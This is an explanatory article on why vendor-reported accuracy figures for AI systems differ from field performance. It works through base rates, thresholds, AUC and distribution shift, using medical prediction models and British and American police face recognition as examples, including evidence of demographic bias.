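# The gap between vendor-reported accuracy and field performance of deployed AI

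## What an accuracy figure measures

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish accuracy figures, and police forces, hospitals and software firms rely partly on these figures when deciding what to buy. Independent researchers who test the same systems in use have often found lower accuracy. A reported figure here is the accuracy number that a system's developer, seller or operator publishes, and field performance is how well the system works with the people, inputs and working conditions it encounters in use. The two can differ for ordinary reasons as well as because of misconduct, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what the figure measures.

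FaceFirst, a Californian seller of face recognition software, advertised an identification rate above 95% on its website. Its 2015 contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, which ran a face search system for local police, offered "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product. *D. Accuracy*, a chapter of Perpetual Lineup, a 2016 investigation into American police face recognition, quotes both statements and traces the 95% figure to a government-sponsored test from 2006. The algorithm came from a supplier, Cognitec, which had almost certainly changed it a great deal by the time of the San Diego contract.

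According to Perpetual Lineup, officers in San Diego used the system to search 1.4 million mug shots and identify people they had arrested or detained. They photographed these people with phones and tablets. A state law later shut the system down after about 65,500 scans, which apparently had not helped in a single arrest, according to a magazine report cited by the trade news site Biometric Update.

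The disclaimer is weak evidence that the software worked badly, since a cautious lawyer would include one either way and a seller cannot control a customer's cameras. Still, San Diego had a nine-year-old accuracy figure from other people's photographs and no promise about accuracy on its own photographs. Buyers can ask for more, as the San Francisco police did when they required bidders to show an error rate of 1% or better and to pass a verification test on delivery.

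### Counting hits and errors

An identification rate is a form of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system catches. In a face search, the true cases are the people who are in the database. The rate does not measure what happens when officers search for someone who is not in it, so a buyer needs other measures for those searches.

Most of these systems give each person, image or recording a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Accuracy figures are calculated from counts of four outcomes: true cases flagged, true cases missed, non-cases flagged and non-cases left alone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports these counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a 10% threshold,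 ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and missed 20. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumours and left the other 296 alone.

| Measure | What it counts | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the thing looked for is among those examined | 434 of 894 (49%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system catches | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| False positive rate | Share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags | 164 of 460 (36%) |
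| Positive predictive value | Share of the system's alerts that are correct | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Overall accuracy | Share of everyone whom the system sorts correctly | 710 of 894 (79%) |

Medical papers often give specificity instead of the false positive rate. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, so it is 64% here.

A seller could truthfully advertise this model with 95%, 79% or 72%, because each figure measures something different. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, but nobody knows who has cancer at the time of the test. A doctor starts from an alert, as does positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged women who have cancer. The unimpressive 79% partly reflects the choice of a 10% threshold, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a malignant tumour, on the view that a missed cancer is much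 worse. A higher threshold would spare some women surgery and miss more cancers.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

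An AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the model would then advise against major surgery for women at extremely high risk. Specialists disagree about how much of a problem this is. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, warn that the AUC can be misleadingly high when the condition is rare. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it is meant to measure only ranking. Both groups agree that even a very high AUC does not show that a tool is useful. Harm arises when a buyer takes an AUC of 0.91 to mean that the tool is right 91% of the time.

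### Rare cases and the base rate

Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and someone applies it to a million people, of whom 100 are true cases. It catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are correct, or about 1%.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

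The share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate. For the same test, it is 99% at a base rate of 50%, 92% at 10%, and 1% at 1 in 10,000, the case above. In that case, the test's overall accuracy across the million is 99%, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

Moving the threshold helps, at a price. Assume for illustration that the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Then the same system, looking at the same million people, can run at any of these settings:

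| False positive rate | True cases caught, of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% |

The AUC is just over 0.999 in every row. Even with a ranking that good, and after accepting 18 misses among the 100 true cases, more than half the alerts are false.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the American government, worked through this arithmetic for lie detectors long before current AI. It assumed an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the reviewers thought polygraphs could achieve in the field. Among 10,000 employees including 10 spies, a threshold strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also wrongly flag 1,598 loyal employees. A more lenient threshold would wrongly flag only 39 and classify over 99.5% of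 people correctly, but it would miss 8 of the 10 spies.

If the same hypothetical test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council calculated how many false alarms come with each correct one across a range of conditions and found that the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the quality of the test. So a buyer who knows a system's sensitivity and false positive rate but not how common true cases are cannot tell whether to believe an alert.

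### Where a figure can change between test and use

The sensitivity and false positive rate, treated as fixed so far, also change in practice. The safeguard is external validation, in which a system is tested, preferably by people who did not build it, on data from places or times that were not used to build it. ADNEX's developers used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the table came later, between 2015 and 2019. Testing on a held-back part of the original data catches some errors, but it is a weaker check because the hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient are the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a single external test is a snapshot of one setting.

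Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can arise from differences in the patients examined. In a study of ovarian cancer models across 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. The AUC does not depend on the base rate itself, but it falls when patients are more alike, because the model has less to distinguish them by. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a similar problem with the Wells score, a scoring rule for leg clots. Its developers built it on hospital outpatients, and it does not adequately rule out clots in patients who see a family doctor.

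Accuracy also depends on the quality of the input. In 2006 and 2007, the same years in which FaceFirst's supplier scored its 95%, German police tried live face recognition in Mainz railway station. The system recognised about 60% of the people it should have by day and 10–20% at night, with overall rates averaging 17% to 29%. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid later filled a watchlist with blurred camera stills and employees' phone pictures, according to a 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In one five-day period, Rite Aid's system sent more than 900 alerts for a single face, from over 130 stores between New York and Seattle.

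Cleaner data can hurt a model's performance, just as poor images can. Van Calster and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that a model may do worse when predictors are measured under a stricter protocol than its developers used, because it was fitted to the less careful measurements. They also describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex and health, and to 0.52, practically chance, when they also matched for things like the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from how the hospital handled patients, and there is no reason to expect that to carry over to another hospital.

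An accuracy figure also depends on the reference standard, the rule or judgement that determines which answers count as correct. This standard can be less reliable than the score appears. When seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on 52. The same pneumonia detector could therefore score several points higher or lower depending on whose labels the testers used.

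The threshold in use may differ from the one in the test, and customers do not always control it. Klontzas and colleagues say that the threshold of an approved medical tool in Europe sometimes cannot be adjusted. British police, by contrast, set their own. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) tells forces running live face recognition to balance missed matches against false alerts, and to measure accuracy on realistic data of their own. It also explains that sensitivity in the field is much harder to measure than the number of false alerts, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure it, a force has to plant known faces, such as its own officers, in the crowd and count how many the system identifies.

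A reported accuracy figure for an algorithm alone doesn't measure how well people judge its output. In one experiment, Australian passport staff who check possible matches from Cognitec's algorithm were right only half the time, no better than college students, while specially trained examiners did about 20% better. Participants had 18 seconds per decision, which may have been too few. In medicine, the human response can also distort the measured accuracy. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the correct alert is recorded as a false one.

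A model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time without a steady decline in its AUC. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, when the real rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the real rate was 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone watching only the AUC would have missed the problem, while a hospital using a fixed risk threshold would have flagged more and more low-risk patients. *Request For Public Comment* (2025), from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, says that makers still evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks (fixed sets of test items), which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

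### Three kinds of gap

A reported figure and a field result can disagree because the same measure came out lower in use. In an external validation of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' own data and 0.64 in new patients. Not all of that drop was a failure of the models, since about a third of it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the new patients being more similar to one another, as patients in clinical trials often are. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, also had a lower AUC than reported when outsiders tested it.

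The two sides may also have quoted different measures, both correctly. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of an approved detector of lung clots with 94% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, its overall accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alerts are false. In a study where half the scans show a clot, only about 5% of its alerts would be false. In studies submitted for regulatory approval, the condition is commonly present in around half the cases, mainly because rare conditions would otherwise require enormous samples. A buyer who expects the same share of false alerts as in the approval study will therefore find far more, even if nobody misreported anything.

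Arguments over police face recognition often involve different error rates calculated from the same results. The College of Policing suggests at most one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the cameras. Suppose 50,000 people pass, and the system makes 50 false alerts and correctly spots eight wanted people. The force can report a false alert rate of 0.1%, while a critic can report that 86% of the alerts were wrong.

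Sometimes a vendor has no adequate test behind its claim. Workado advertised a detector that it said could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The complaint described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company had no competent evidence for that figure, and that the model had been tuned only for academic text while customers were using it on marketing copy. In testing on non-academic text, its accuracy was about 53%.

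The 53% figure needs as much scrutiny as the 98% figure. An FTC official said the product did no better than a coin toss, which is fair if the test used equal amounts of human and AI writing. However, the agency's notice describes the 53% as the result on AI-generated text. If the test contained only such text, the figure is a sensitivity, the share of AI text that the detector caught, and the coin-toss comparison depends on how often it also flagged human writing as AI. Either way, 53% is far below 98%. The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. Under the order, the company may advertise accuracy only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day.

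## Live face recognition on British streets

Several British police forces point cameras at busy streets and compare passing faces with a list of people they want to find. These forces have plenty of evidence about accuracy, unlike San Diego's police, who had one old figure from other people's photographs. The Metropolitan Police in London and Essex Police publish counts from their deployments, and outside researchers have sent actors past the cameras to see how many the software would recognise. People who read the same results disagree about how accurate the systems are, partly because they divide the errors by different totals.

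### From camera to alert

Before a deployment, officers put together a watchlist of photographs. In Essex it averages about 2,000 entries, mainly suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people at risk of harm. The software converts each photograph into a numerical description of the face. Cameras on a marked van film the street, and when a face in the video is large enough, the software converts it in the same way and scores its similarity to every entry. If the best score reaches the threshold, officers receive an alert. If it does not, the software deletes the passer-by's data within seconds.

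An operator then compares the two pictures by eye, and officers who stop the person check their identity. Some wanted people's faces are never compared. The software may process only some of the faces or video frames to keep up with the crowd, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023).

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, so a false alert rate means little without the size of the list. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, a passer-by who is not on a list of N photographs triggers a false alert with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when the result is small. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, relied on this proportionality in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial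 Recognition* (2026), its test of the software that Essex Police use. It found a false alert rate of 0.17% with 180,000 photographs, or roughly one wrong match per 100 million comparisons, and scaled the rate down to 0.002% for a list of 1,800.

### Errors per passer-by and errors per alert

Police forces tend to calculate the false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of people who pass the cameras, while critics divide them by the total number of alerts. South Wales Police used live face recognition in Cardiff around the Champions League football final in June 2017. The system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297, or 93%, were wrong. The force blamed poor photographs from partner agencies. About 170,000 people came to the city for the match. If each of them passed the cameras once, which is only a rough guess, the system wrongly flagged about 1.4% of them.

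In London, the Metropolitan Police and the researchers who reviewed its trials publicly disagreed over how to calculate the error rate. The force had commissioned the review from researchers at the University of Essex, who observed six trials in Soho, Romford and Stratford. Only eight of the 42 matches were correct, so the reviewers called the system 81% inaccurate (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The force criticised the findings and preferred to divide the errors by the total number of faces the cameras had processed, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

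Both sides' arithmetic was correct. The 0.1% is a shopper's chance of triggering a false alert. The 81% is the share of alerts counted as wrong, which matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. It is slightly too harsh because it includes matches that nobody could check after officers lost the person in the crowd.

In a 2026 trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The false positive rate was about 1 in 330,000, but 100% of the alerts were wrong. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the police had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one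 false match and no arrests directly from the system. A percentage calculated from a single alert is almost no evidence of how well the software works. The counts also don't show whether the trial found nobody because no wanted people came past or because the cameras missed them.

The Metropolitan Police now does well on both measures. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its system scanned more than three million faces at a threshold of 0.6 and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 (99.5%) were correct. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* attributes 962 arrests to the deployments. Better software and a stricter threshold probably explain much of the change since 2019, but the share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras.

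The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, and that officers did not stop four of the ten. Black people make up about 14% of London's population, though perhaps a larger share of those who pass the vans. Even if that share were 40%, a system that made mistakes equally often with everyone would have eight or more Black people among ten wrongly flagged only about once in 80 times. The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is mistaken for whom, so the software may not be the only cause.

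### What the Essex Police log can show

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight, supplied through Digital Barriers. In early 2025 the force published results from 38 deployments, with 383,356 match attempts, 61 alerts and one false match. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives the overall accuracy as 99.9997%, which Corsight promoted as proof of dependability.

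The 99.9997% figure includes every passer-by who triggered no alert as a correct result. If the 60 people correctly flagged were the only wanted people who came past, a system that never raised an alert would have scored 99.98%. The system's alerts were correct 98% of the time, which is a good result and a more informative measure.

The log contains no figure for sensitivity because it records only alerts. When the software misses a wanted person, it deletes their data, as it does for an innocent passer-by.

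One replay gave the force limited evidence of how many wanted people its system misses. After the first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, staff reran the recorded footage with the same watchlist and a threshold of 40 instead of 55. Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, reports in *Equality impact assessment* that the replay flagged the same five people as the live deployment and four more. The four looked like people on the watchlist, but staff could not be certain. One of the original five was the false alert, so if the four extra matches were genuine, the live system had found four wanted people and missed four.

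The replay suggested that the system might be missing about half its targets at a time when the published accuracy was 99.9997%. However, eight people are far too few for a reliable rate, and the replay could not reveal anyone who scored below 40.

### Two tests with known faces

In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system by sending 188 paid actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, it correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and false matches were extremely rare, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

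The National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on video that police had recorded during five deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 people, mostly actors and extras, who walked past the cameras a total of 3,988 times. The laboratory ran the video once with these people's photographs on the watchlist, to count hits, and once without them, to count false alerts. The rest of the watchlist consisted of about 180,000 police custody photographs.

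| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alerts, with 180,000 photographs | Expected false alert rate, with 1,800 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory had already used the same recordings to test software from NEC, a Japanese company, for the Metropolitan Police. In that study, published in 2023, NEC's system also identified 89% of people at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, its false alerts disproportionately affected Black people, so police forces treated 0.6 as the minimum.

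Corsight's software had a sensitivity of 89% in one test and 51% in the other, both at a threshold of 55. Chance cannot explain the gap, because with 188 actors, the Cambridge figure should be within about seven percentage points of the true rate for those conditions.

The conditions differed in ways that probably favoured the laboratory's figure. Its subjects walked through a marked zone on bright, sunny days and were told not to look down at a phone as they approached the camera. Their watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody pictures and were taken the same day. Real watchlists can include photographs several years old. The laboratory also processed recorded video, whereas the Cambridge actors walked past a live system in February that had to process faces in real time. Sensitivity varied even within the laboratory's recordings, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to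 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

These differences are plausible causes, but neither study measures how much each one contributed. The county's ethics committee suggested bringing the two teams together to see whether they can explain why their results differ (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

The police log does not include wanted people the system missed, so it cannot be used to tell which rate applies on the street. By February 2026 Essex Police had recorded 350 positive alerts. The system would have missed about 40 other wanted people at the laboratory detection rate of 89%, and about 340 at the Cambridge rate.

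The system produced fewer false alerts on the street than the laboratory's estimate implied. At the estimated rate of 1 in 57,000, the 2,586,230 faces the force had scanned would have produced about 45 false alerts, but Jennings counts four. The estimate was uncertain because it rests on seven false alerts involving three people. Two of the three were Black and one was Asian, and the laboratory used a watchlist balanced between Asian, Black and White faces. Essex is mostly White, which may account for part of the difference.

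### Why the studies disagree about bias

Both studies found that the software recognised Black men most reliably. The Cambridge researchers judged the difference between Black participants and others statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but the National Physical Laboratory did not. The two results are compatible, although several people have read them as contradictory.

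The gap between the identification rates for Black and White people was bigger in Cambridge than in the laboratory's test. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 White people were on the watchlist, the system would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people. In the laboratory, the rates at a threshold of 55 were 90.8% for Black subjects and 87.6% for White subjects. Rates can differ less between groups when a system recognises nearly everyone.

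The laboratory's statistical test was also broad, comparing six groups at once by ethnicity and gender. It produced a p-value of 0.15, meaning that if the software treated all six equally, chance would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%. The software identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men, a gap of about three standard errors, which would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. But it is the widest of 15 possible gaps, and picking it after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so the laboratory's caution is reasonable. Still, a non-significant result doesn't show that the groups are equal. The difference here is in the same direction as in the Cambridge result, and the two together make a real difference more likely.

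More of the laboratory's Black subjects walked on 28 July 2022, the day with the highest recognition rate, so part of the gap may come from the conditions that day.

Higher sensitivity for Black people means that wanted Black people are more likely to be caught than wanted White people. The evidence is thinner on false alerts, which affect people who are not wanted. The Cambridge report says that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although one in four people in the sample was Black, and that this was unlikely to be chance alone (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). If Black people were no more likely than others to be misidentified, a disparity this large would occur about 4% of the time. Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification.

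The Cambridge researchers suggested that the force could safely lower the threshold, which would catch more wanted people and might narrow the gap in sensitivity. In the laboratory's data, however, lower thresholds widened the gap in false alerts. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 180,000 photographs, the software wrongly flagged Black women on 2.67% of their walks and White people on none. The expected rate for Black women drops to 0.027% with a list of 1,800, which is within the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000 (0.1%), but it exceeds that limit with a list of 18,000.

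Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised Essex Police not to set the threshold above 55, or below 50 without exceptional need. Lowering it from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but Taylor thought this did not necessarily justify 0.23% more false alarms. Essex Police kept it at 55. The 0.23% appears to come from the test with 180,000 photographs. With the 2,000 that the force normally uses, the increase would be about one false alert per 40,000 passers-by, so the case for a lower threshold is stronger than the 0.23% suggests.

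### The pause and the results since

Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes this to three false alerts in nine days, while a spokesperson later cited the potential bias in the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

The force changed several settings. The software now rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and it tries to match a face in the video only once the face reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. Corsight also altered the algorithm and says this reduced the disparity between groups.

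Essex Police attribute all four false alerts to poor-quality images. The force's own assessment only partly supports this. The photograph behind the first August error was so small that the system should have refused it. The second was of reasonable quality, according to Jennings, and its match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third, a large file showing a missing child in profile, produced a score of 75.46. A side view is a poor basis for a match, but a minimum size requirement would not have excluded this photograph. In the laboratory's test, which used front-facing photographs, no false alert scored above 61.

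Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. By late July the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate of 1 in 57,000, the expected number of false alerts for that many scans was about six. However, the force's published log lists one unexplained "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no incorrect alerts.

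Alerts have also become more frequent, at one per 2,000 faces compared with one per 7,400 before the pause, although the watchlists have barely grown. The updated software may be catching people whom the old version missed, or officers may be choosing better places and more local suspects. Another test with actors could help distinguish between these explanations by showing whether sensitivity has risen above the 50.7% measured in February 2025.

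### Whether test scores carry over to the street

Critics of Essex Police argued from the start that it had relied on scores from elsewhere. In its first published impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, a number taken from the test of NEC's software. Essex's supplier was Corsight, and similarity scores from different algorithms are not on a common scale, so NEC's 0.6 is no guide to where Corsight's threshold should be set. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* also objected that the force had repeated misleading claims from Corsight. The company had cited the American standards institute NIST as evidence that its algorithm was the least biased, but the critics found nothing in NIST's records to support that.

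Corsight also cited a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security in which its software identified 99.8% of people. The later results were 89% on recorded street video and 51% from working police vans. The software versions may have differed, so the conditions may not explain the whole drop, but the 99.8% figure was a poor guide to how the software would perform for the force in Chelmsford.

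Essex Police ran a two-day trial of its system with its own officers in July 2024 and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. Big Brother Watch therefore overstated the case when it accused the force of deploying a system it "had not even tested". The trial could show that the equipment worked, but it was too small to detect rare errors or modest differences between groups.

Some researchers think the public underestimates the technology. According to an article in Policing Insight, the system British police use to search their databases returns the right identity in 99% of cases. The article also reports that people comparing two faces side by side had error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests. The 99% figure applies to searches of stored photographs, which is a different task from spotting someone in a moving crowd. The human error rates are relevant on the street,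 but they also undermine the safeguard that police forces emphasise most, which is that an officer compares the two pictures before anyone is stopped.

In reply to the critics, Essex Police point out that they commissioned both independent studies and that the laboratory used footage from real deployments. In *Live Facial Recognition*, the force also accepts that no single figure can describe accuracy. Its main defence is that the software rarely flags the wrong person, which the street record supports. The document says that both studies showed the algorithm performing "at a high level", but omits the Cambridge finding that it missed about half the people it was meant to find.

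## Face searches in police photo databases

Essex Police's cameras compare each passer-by with about 2,000 photographs. After a crime, detectives in Britain and the United States also compare a single picture of an unknown person, often from a shop camera, phone or doorbell, with millions of stored photographs. Published accuracy figures for these searches often exceed 99%, and independent tests support them, at least on good pictures. But by one count, American police have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after relying on such searches.

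### What a search returns

The software scores how similar the crime-scene picture is to each photograph in the database, then lists the candidates from highest score to lowest. Police can limit the length of the list and set a minimum score for inclusion. Without a minimum score, the list always fills up, even if the culprit is not in the database. The highest-scoring person then comes first, and only a low score might suggest that the match is wrong.

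Sensitivity is measured only on searches for people who are in the database. When the person is not in it, any search that returns a candidate is a false positive. Without a threshold, every search returns a candidate, so the false positive rate is 100%.

People whose photographs are on file can become suspects in towns they have never visited if a database search falsely matches them, whereas a false alert on the street affects someone walking past the camera.

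### The American benchmark

NIST, the American standards institute, tests face search algorithms that companies submit. It distinguishes "investigation", a search with no score threshold, from "identification", a search that returns only candidates who score above a threshold.

The test pictures are much better than most crime-scene images. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2021) then removed pictures that did not belong in the mugshot set, such as profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and every algorithm missed fewer matches as a result. Removing them was a fair correction to the test, but a detective whose only picture of a burglar is a side view cannot discard it.

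On these terms the leading systems are very accurate. In July 2024 an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of true matches, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests. The largest test used a database of 12 million people, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). A ranking compares algorithms, but a police force also needs to know how many errors to expect on its own pictures.

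Some authorities use the benchmark as an entry requirement. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group but leaves the percentage blank. A rule like this can keep out bad software, but it cannot ensure that a match from a blurred picture is correct.

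### Over 99% correct, with unequal false positives

All British police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. They run around 25,000 face searches a month with software from Cognitec, whose algorithm was behind FaceFirst's 95% figure in San Diego. If the right person is in the database, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, bought the software, so this is an operator's figure, but it comes from an independent test.

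The National Physical Laboratory describes that test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in its test of live cameras, again with about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by ethnicity and gender. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database, using custody-style pictures, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two. The software could not process the picture in the remaining search.

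The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the database. The false positive rates in these searches differed sharply by ethnicity:

| Threshold | Sensitivity, everyone | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
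| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The 99% and the 5.5% are compatible because they come from different kinds of searches. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found 98.7% of White, 99.4% of Asian and 99.2% of Black subjects who were in the database. The groups differed in searches for people who were not in it.

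Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches for Black suspects and 1,000 for White suspects at that threshold, and only 100 suspects in each group are in the database. The software finds about 99 of those 100 in each group. For the 900 suspects in each group who aren't in the database, it returns wrong candidates in about 50 searches for Black suspects and fewer than one for White suspects. About a third of the searches that return candidates for Black suspects would therefore produce false leads, even though sensitivity is 99% for both groups.

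Black women had the highest false positive rate at this threshold, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. Since the database contained equal numbers from each group, the most likely explanation is that the software gives higher similarity scores to pictures of two different Black women than to pictures of two different White women. A stricter threshold removes the false positives but creates a different inequality. At 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black subjects.

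Which groups are falsely matched most often also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 to reflect the demographic mix of people police arrest. Black women then made up 9% of the false top candidates, down from 37% when it searched for every group equally. They were still overrepresented, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

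These percentages differ from the ones detectives experience. The national database is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, so it contains many more lookalikes. If false positives rose in proportion, the 0.04% for White subjects would become roughly 4%. The laboratory's pictures were also in focus, with the subject's eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. Camera footage from a crime is often much worse, and the laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores enough to require a different threshold.

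### The higher threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but also described complaints that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

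At 25,000 searches a month, this would be a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The forces counted the difference as lost leads, but a possible match can be the wrong person, and the two percentages do not show how many were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced sensitivity by only seven percentage points. The police lost three-quarters of their results, so either many of those results were wrong or correct matches from poor pictures score much lower than the laboratory's did, and probably both. A follow-up of a few hundred cases could have shown how much each contributed before the council decided.

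The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office's claim of "over 99%" accuracy suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or below, because the laboratory measured sensitivity that high only in that range, where the overall false positive rate was at least 2.7%. The claim also suggests that police normally work in the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the bias arises.

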